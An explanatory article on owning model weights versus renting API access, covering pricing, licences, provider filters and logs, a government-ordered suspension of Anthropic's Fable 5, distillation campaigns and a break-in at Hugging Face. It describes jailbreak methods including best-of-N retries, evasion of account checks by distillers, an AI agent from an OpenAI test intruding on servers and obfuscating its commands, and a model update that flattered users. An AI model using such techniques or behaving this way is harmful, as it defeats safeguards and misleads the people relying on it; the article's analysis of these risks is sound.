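# Owning model weights or renting access by the token: control, accountability and misuse

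## Model weights, tokens and the forms of access in between

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends mostly on its weights, a very large file of numbers, and developers differ in whom they give that file to. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models, GPT and Claude, on servers they control; customers send requests to those servers and pay by the amount of text. Other developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States, post weights on the internet, where anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model privately and retrain it. Paying for access resembles renting and downloading the weights resembles owning, though neither word fits exactly. The two arrangements differ in who can see the requests, alter the model and cut off access, and therefore in who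 can prevent misuse or answer for it.

### What the weights do

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight. Running the model also requires code that implements its architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that use the weights.

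Those calculations operate on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often more than 100,000. Software first splits the user's text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through dozens of layers, multiplying them by matrices of weights and mixing information from different positions in the text. At the end comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. If z(v) is the score of token v, the probability that v comes next is

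p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In the basic procedure, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds.

An example with invented numbers shows why control of the weights matters. Suppose someone asks a model for help with a burglary, and the model can begin its reply with only three tokens: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "I" with 1 and "Sure" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Now suppose further training changes the weights so that "Sure" scores 3, while the other scores, the request and the code stay the same. The probability of "Sure" rises to about 67 percent, and that of "Sorry" falls to about 24 percent.

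Training sets a model's weights, and generating text does not change them. Training has two stages. In the first, often called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of general text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the US start-up pretrained its first model on 45 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

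Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on new examples or rewards. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own attempts and make the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the same company ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks for its next model, and for many of them an automated grader judged how the model had approached the problem as well as whether the code passed. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. The effects of this safety training are stored in the weights, so every copy includes them. A filter that a company runs on incoming requests or outgoing answers is separate software, and a person who downloads the weights gets it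 only if the developer releases it too.

NTIA noted that customizing an existing model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore skip the more demanding stage.

### Requests by the token

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. For a language model, the request normally contains a customer's key, the name of a model and some text, and the server sends back tokens. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's newest model this way on launch day, using a one-line command to ask for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Willison could use the model but could not download it, because Moonshot had only promised to release the weights in early November.

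Providers charge by the token because computation grows with the number of tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Output usually costs more because a server can process input tokens together but must generate output tokens one at a time. In some models, the computation per token also differs between input and output. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to DeepSeek (2026).

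Many providers also give a discount for text that the server has processed recently. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse stored intermediate results, called a cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists that model's off-peak prices as $0.003 per million cached input tokens, $0.15 per million uncached input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. A coding agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly while it works on a task. If one of its requests contains 100,000 tokens, 95,000 of them cached, and the answer is 2,000 tokens long, the call costs about a fifth of a cent. Without the cache, it would cost about seven times as much.

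Token prices vary widely between models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news story about a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Someone who runs downloaded weights pays for machines, electricity and staff rather than by the token.

### Open weights, open source and "owning" a model

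An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, which is a stronger claim. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reserves that term for models whose weights and code are openly available, whose training data is sufficiently documented, and whose licence lets people use, study, modify and share them freely. Experts still disagree about how much of the training process developers must disclose, but few prominent releases come close to meeting the definition under any interpretation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for.

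Most fully open models come from research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from Ai2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between fully open and weights-only releases because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data. An organization can run and retrain a model with only its weights, but the weights do not show what went into making it. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay advises organizations to be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

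"Owning" a model is an imprecise term too, because a person who downloads weights normally holds a copy under a licence, much as the buyer of a novel owns the book but not the copyright. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, for example, permits anyone who obtains the files to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, publish, sublicense and sell them, free of charge. Moonshot keeps the copyright, gives no warranty, disclaims liability, and requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models once their group's revenue passes $20 million in a year. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, a short standard licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

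A copy of the weights also gives its holder physical possession, which no licence grants. A developer can withdraw a licence or sue over a breach, but NTIA pointed out that a developer who has released weights cannot take them back or moderate how people use them. An API customer, even one with a generous contract, holds nothing that still works after the provider turns the server off.

### Five forms of access

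Several forms of access fall between the closed server and the public download. Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* set out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps between February and November, initially holding back the full version over fears of misuse. Solaiman's scale concerns what a developer chooses to release. For questions of control and accountability, it helps to consider the customer's side as well and ask who holds four powers.

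| Arrangement | Who can see requests | Who can change the model | Who can refuse service | Who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| API with provider-run fine-tuning | The provider, which also receives the training examples | The provider; the customer only through the methods on offer | The provider, for the tuned version too | The provider; the customer does not receive the tuned weights |
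| Hosted open-weight model | The host (the developer only if it is the host) | The host; the customer by downloading a copy and retraining it | The host, but the customer can go to another host | Anyone |
| Hosted training service with download | The service, while the work runs on its machines | The customer, through the service's training tools | The service, until the customer has downloaded the result | The customer, for the trained result; anyone, for a base model with public weights |
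| Weights on the user's own machines | The user | The user | Nobody, as long as the user keeps a copy and the machines | The user, within the licence |

A customer with only API access controls only the text of the request. The provider decides which model answers, even when the request names one. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would answer all requests for its V4-Pro model with V4.1-Flash until a successor was ready. Because V4-Pro's weights were public, customers who preferred it could in principle run it elsewhere, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

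Fine-tuning run by the provider gives the customer a little more influence. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version on them and keeps it on its own servers. To see how much researchers get from such services, Miller and colleagues examined 258 papers that needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models. Of the eight broad kinds of use they identified, five were possible only with the weights and two, fine-tuning and the examination of a model's internals, mostly required them. The eighth was prompting, which was almost the only use found in the papers on closed models. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, so the study does not cover the newest services, but it gives a reason to expect the limits to last, which is that a company exposes more of its intellectual property when it opens its API further.

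To the customer, a hosted open-weight model looks the same as an ordinary API, except that several companies can sell access to the same model. Moonshot had a strong reason to want other companies to host its model in July 2026, when it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" in which other companies had invested. Customers can also choose which company to trust with their requests, and the developer may never learn who they are.

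Hosted training services are harder to classify. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets customers train a model on the company's machines and download the result, often as an adapter, a small file of changes to be added to the original weights. When Inkling 2 Small appeared on Tinker on 5 November 2026, the company kept its weights closed pending outside safety tests. Customers could fine-tune the model but could not download their trained versions until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week. The release moved the model from the second row of the table to the fourth and allowed existing customers to take their trained versions elsewhere.

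Users who run the weights on their own machines hold all four powers. But many who "self-host" rent their computers from a cloud company, which can still close the account. Miller and colleagues likewise say that no outside organization can oversee or limit the use of downloaded weights unless the user chooses to run them on someone else's infrastructure. Renting is hard to avoid with the largest models, since few organizations have hardware that can hold a file of more than a terabyte in working memory. Many developers now offer several forms of access at once. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon offers its Ergo model both through Bedrock, its hosting service, and as a download.

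### Who releases capable open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December and ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, first among open-weight models with 337 points. It was about three months behind the closed frontier, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released a revised V4.1-Flash in October. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular base for other developers, with more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. American companies returned to open-weight releases during the year. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it first among US open-weight models with 323 points. Amazon's announcement (2026) compared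 Ergo with open-weight models from Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling 2 Small), Meta (Muse Spark Open), Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra) and the French company Mistral (Mistral Large 4). OpenAI and Google also publish smaller open-weight families but keep their most capable models behind an API. National labels can mislead, because most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that US organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face survey reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

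## What the provider controls when access is rented

When a customer rents access to a model, everything between the request and the response runs on software that the provider wrote and can change without asking. Providers order the steps differently and run some of them at the same time, but most requests to a leading closed model go through the same kinds of checks.

### One request from start to finish

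Suppose a small software company wants to use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, to look for security flaws in its own code. It first needs an account, which gives the provider a name, a means of payment and a network address, and the provider can require more. In April 2025 Singh, a reporter for India's Business Standard, described an identity check that OpenAI was considering for some of its coming models. An organization would submit a government-issued identity document, which could verify only one organization every 90 days, and OpenAI could still reject the applicant. Passing such a check does not unlock every model, because OpenAI reviews access to some of them separately. Anthropic began asking some individual subscribers for an identity document and a selfie in April 2026, but not its API or enterprise customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude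 Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them, for example when someone appeals.

By opening an account, the company also agrees to a usage policy, which the provider writes, interprets and can revise. The policy gives the provider grounds to act later through its software and staff, but does not block anything by itself.

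When the software company sends its code for review, a classifier scans the request before the model processes it. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that estimate whether a request is dangerous. *Behold Mythos!* reported at the launch that Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) and building cutting-edge AI. Depending on the settings, a flagged request is refused or sent to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, with a notice to the user. The company may then get its code review from a model it did not ask for. Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

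The provider also decides how suspicious a request must look before the filter stops it, and the customer can't see or change that threshold. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 requests about code come from attackers. A lenient setting might stop 14 of those 20 along with 500 honest requests, while a strict setting might stop 19 along with 5,000 honest requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberately strict setting, with a much larger "safety margin" of blocked but probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch.

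Text that passes the filter usually reaches the model with other text around it. A business that builds on an API normally writes a "system prompt", standing instructions that come before whatever its users type. The provider can read those instructions and add its own. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. The customer sees only its own words and the answer, and cannot check what else the sequence contained.

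The model then generates its answer using weights, hardware and settings that the provider chose. Safety training can make it decline a request that the filter let through. A second classifier can scan the tokens as the model produces them and stop the answer partway. If that happens, the customer may not learn which rule was responsible.

The provider may keep a record after an exchange ends. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of most API traffic for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier results. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps no API conversations by default, except those with its most capable models and those that use features requiring storage. It may keep a flagged session for up to two years.

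Automated systems search such records for patterns, and staff may read what the systems flag. Dataconomy, a technology news site, lists some of the users OpenAI has cut off after looking at patterns of behaviour: a crime network apparently based in Cambodia, a Russian influence operation that wrote prompts for video generators, and accounts linked to the Chinese government that wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. Any one of their requests could have looked ordinary. When the provider suspends an account, the account's key stops working, and so does every product the customer has built on it. The customer can appeal, but the company that suspended the account also decides the appeal.

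### Changes under the same name

API providers often offer a model under both a general name, such as "gpt-5.5", and a dated name, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which identifies a fixed version, or snapshot. The provider can switch the general name to newer weights overnight, without any change to the customer's program. ChatGPT users noticed one such switch in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the new version flattered them so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Customers who "pin" a version by requesting the dated snapshot avoid unexpected switches and can test a new model before adopting it.

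Pinning a model version fixes the weights but not necessarily the filters around them. When Fable 5 came back from a suspension on 1 July 2026, it had a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A programmer who sent the same request twice could have had an answer from Fable 5 in early June and from Opus 4.8 in July. Customers can catch such changes by running a fixed set of test questions every week, but the test will not show whether the weights, the instructions or a filter caused the change.

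Providers also retire pinned versions, because old models occupy machines that they want for new ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after an outcry. It shut down its video-generation API on 24 September 2026, and the documentation does not guarantee that customers can still download their videos. Retirement is especially awkward for researchers, who can no longer repeat an experiment on the model they used unless its weights are public, as they are for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

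### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the customer's training examples, typically prompts paired with the desired answers, before training starts. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would run customers' training data through its moderation filter and a checker built on GPT-4. After training, the provider can test the resulting model for harmful answers. The customer gets a new model name to use in its requests.

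Because the tuned model never leaves the provider, every request to it can pass through the same filters and logs as before. The provider also holds the customer's training examples, which may be commercially sensitive. OpenAI stores fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it and does not offer its zero-retention terms for that service. Screening the examples gives limited protection, because examples that look harmless individually can still erode a model's safety training. The provider must then rely more on the filters outside the weights.

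### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving an order from the US government on 12 June 2026, three days after it released them. The two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

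Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to apply the order selectively, and it had no reliable way to verify that in real time. The identity check it had begun for some subscribers would not have been enough, because it left out business customers and accepted driving licences, which do not normally state nationality. So the company switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to establish who their users were.

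The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later traced the matter to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. That fear had some basis, because only the safeguards kept ordinary Fable customers from unrestricted use of a model that,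 by Anthropic's own description, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed none of those special abilities. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension took from them. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, although the company adds that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not check its case.

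The secrecy also left the legal basis uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that it was probably the export control act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular buyers in China, but applying the power to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that applying the order's standard to all the leading developers would essentially halt their new releases.

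Anthropic complied anyway. Its lawsuit at the time concerned the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March after a quarrel over military uses of its models. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post that Kahn quotes.

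On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

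If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a letter to one company would have closed it in an evening, because the provider kept the weights. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost the service for almost three weeks. Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world were now wary of depending on models that someone can pull from the market. A company running downloaded weights would have kept its model that night, regardless of what export law might require of a developer who wants to publish a new model.

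### Filters that fail and logs that cost privacy

Anthropic doubts that any provider can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. By the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the company expects that someone eventually will. It wants the industry to grade each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how hard it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

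Persistence helps an attacker a great deal. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95 percent. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones cannot detect the repeated attempts.

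Anthropic's main argument for a rule it introduced with Fable and Mythos was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples, and requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Individual subscribers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organizations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider discards each exchange once it has returned the answer. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

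Many customers still found the rule hard to accept. Banks, hospitals and law firms have confidentiality duties that a promise about reviewers does not satisfy, and even Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI responded first, previewing a system in August that looks for patterns across requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a signal giving the type and severity of a suspected problem, and can act on it without reading the text. A customer who wants to contest the decision can choose to share more.

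Anthropic announced its own version in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs sit in the customer's cloud account, Anthropic's software searches them, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. This suits a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, but it looks less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, since that customer would receive the warnings. Eligible customers could have zero retention until the system was ready, but the 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models, including Fable 5.2, unless the company expressly authorizes an exception.

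### Distillation

A customer can also carry off some of a model's ability without touching its weights. In distillation, someone sends a rented model a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to reduce

L = − Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token of the rented model's answer, given everything before it. Over enough sampled answers, L is lowest when the student's probabilities match those of the rented model on the same prompts. The student keeps its own architecture and arrives at its own weights. It may pick up the rented model's habit of declining some requests if the saved answers include refusals, but the provider's filters and logs do not come with it.

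Buying the answers is cheap. Fable 5's list price is $50 per million output tokens, so a billion cost $50,000, plus the price of the prompts. Providers therefore forbid customers to use their models this way, and they have long complained about it. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

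On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Much of their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes how the companies allegedly got around the account check. They are said to have used resellers that hide who the customer is, a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software allegedly switched to another.

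The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the quantities they give are not enough to show whether it is. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its first model on 45 trillion tokens, so a few billion could not replace pretraining. They could matter a great deal in post-training, which requires far fewer examples and depends more on their quality. The agencies also say Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. By then Fable had been on sale for about three days in June and two weeks in July, which left enough time for a late round of fine-tuning but not for much else. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and the first GPT-5 snapshot dates from August 2025. They may mean later revisions of DeepSeek's models.

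The advisory recommends that providers watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and share what they find with one another. It also recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, called this the most striking proposal because the provider would not tell the user. A customer whom Fable's filter sends to Opus 4.8 gets a notice, but an honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no reason to suspect it.

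Beijing rejected the charges the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless, said distillation was common among AI companies, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Commerce Ministry had responded similarly to an earlier accusation about Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Even if distillation is common,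 these general denials don't address the charge that the companies broke their contracts and disguised their accounts to do it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities acquired this way may not last as providers get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could well slow the training of new student models, but it doesn't remove abilities from those already trained. Once a developer publishes a student model's weights, people can run it without an account that the original provider could suspend.

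## What the user controls when holding the weights, and what it costs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers that they managed themselves, rather than opening an account with Z.ai. Z.ai therefore could not read the test questions, swap the model halfway through or cut the testers off.

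### A private copy that stays the same

A prompt to a local model stays on the machine that runs it. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) points out that this matters most to organizations with trade secrets or regulated data. But if the model works as an agent that searches the web, its searches still leave the machine, and prompts to a copy on rented servers are only as private as the cloud company keeps them.

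The file also stays the same until its holder changes it. A hospital can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and check a year later that it is still using the model it tested. It could keep using that model even under an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. CAISI used its own copy for a similar reason. It warned that the same tests might give different results through Z.ai's API or another company's, especially on security and safeguards. However, an unchanged model keeps its mistakes and has no information about events after its training.

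### What researchers do with weights

Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's CSET, drew their eight kinds of use from published research papers. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for titles and abstracts that named one. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers, 557 in all. They dropped papers that only mentioned a model or only sent it prompts, and counted a use only when they could quote a passage showing it. That left 258 papers, including a few duplicates. They compared each fine-tuning job with what OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed to judge whether it needed the weights.

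The team then reviewed about 200 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 in the same way. In 129 of them, researchers had used the models, always by prompting. The team had to search more widely to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. Of the eight kinds of use, only prompting never requires the weights.

| Use | What researchers do | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
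| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task or field | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study the numbers and processes inside it | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Reduce the memory or computation it needs | Yes | 27% |
| Other modification | Alter it in some other way, for example to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Widen its general knowledge with large amounts of text | Yes | 8% |
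| Combination | Merge models, or parts of them | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send it text and study the answers | No | Left out of this sample |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers did several of these things. They don't measure how common each use is among everyone who downloads a model, since most companies never publish what they do. The "mostly" and "yes" answers can also change. While the study was under way, OpenAI added new training methods to its service but halved the amount of training data a customer could upload, from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Researchers who depend on an API have to plan for both kinds of change.

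Fine-tuning is the most common use of control over the weights. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry questions, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

Compression often determines whether a team can run a model at all. A model with N weights of b bits each takes up N × b/8 bytes. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts about 753 billion weights in GLM-5.2, stored at 16 bits each, or roughly 1.5 terabytes in total. Rounding every weight to 8 bits halves that to 753 gigabytes, and 4 bits would halve it again. CAISI ran the 8-bit version, which Z.ai seems to serve to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to check that the rounding had done no serious damage. Heavier compression does reduce a model's ability, as one team in CSET's sample found with Llama 3. Other teams remove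 weights altogether. Nvidia's researchers cut a model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion, and the result outperformed other models of its size on common language tests.

Combining models can be surprisingly simple. If two models share an architecture, and preferably a common ancestor, a researcher can take a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights,

w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂,

and choose α by trial. One team merged a general model with a biology model, using three different methods, and after some fine-tuning reached about the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical tests. No API allows this, because the researcher needs both sets of numbers.

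Examining a model means reading its intermediate results as it works, or calculating how a small change in the input or the weights would alter its answer. Researchers in Singapore did this to locate layers that mattered for refusing harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the model resist jailbreaks better. Another team used the same kind of access to design images that controlled a model's output more than 80 percent of the time.

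Many of these teams published their altered models. GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, so its holders can do the same. Cooley warns that other open-weight licences limit commercial use, require branding or forbid using the model to build a competitor. It adds that some require anyone who shares a derivative to use the same open terms. Someone who merges two models has to satisfy both licences.

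### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI-driven attack reached the internal servers of Hugging Face, the site where CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many for staff to read quickly.

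Hugging Face wanted language models to read the log, and it first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

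Fortune (2026) reported that the security team tried one unnamed model from a leading US company, whereas Hugging Face describes several models and providers. Without the models' names or the blocked prompts, outsiders can't check how the safeguards behaved. Hugging Face also has an interest in the story because its business depends on open models, although it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

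Later evidence supports the claim that the local model was useful. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller account, published after investigators traced the attack to an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. By then Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from 9 to 13 July. The intruder had encrypted many of its commands and split them into pieces, but open-weight models, chiefly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of them.

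CAISI's tests suggest why GLM-5.2 complied. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Hugging Face therefore probably didn't need to retrain it. A model with stricter safety training might have refused to process the same log, even on the company's own servers.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. But a reader commented under the post that Hugging Face had spare chips, and smaller victims may not.

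### What a copy does not include

The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 needs 753 gigabytes of fast memory for the weights alone, plus more for each conversation it is handling. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used, has about 1,130 gigabytes of this memory and draws around 10 kilowatts at full load. Someone has to buy or rent that server, house it and power it. A cloud company can raise the rental price, and a government can restrict the sale of the chips.

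Model weights usually come without the original training data. None of the eight model families in CSET's study had open pretraining data or a full account of how the developer used it. A holder who sees such a model give a wrong or biased answer may be unable to trace it to its source. Fully open models such as OLMo allow that kind of research.

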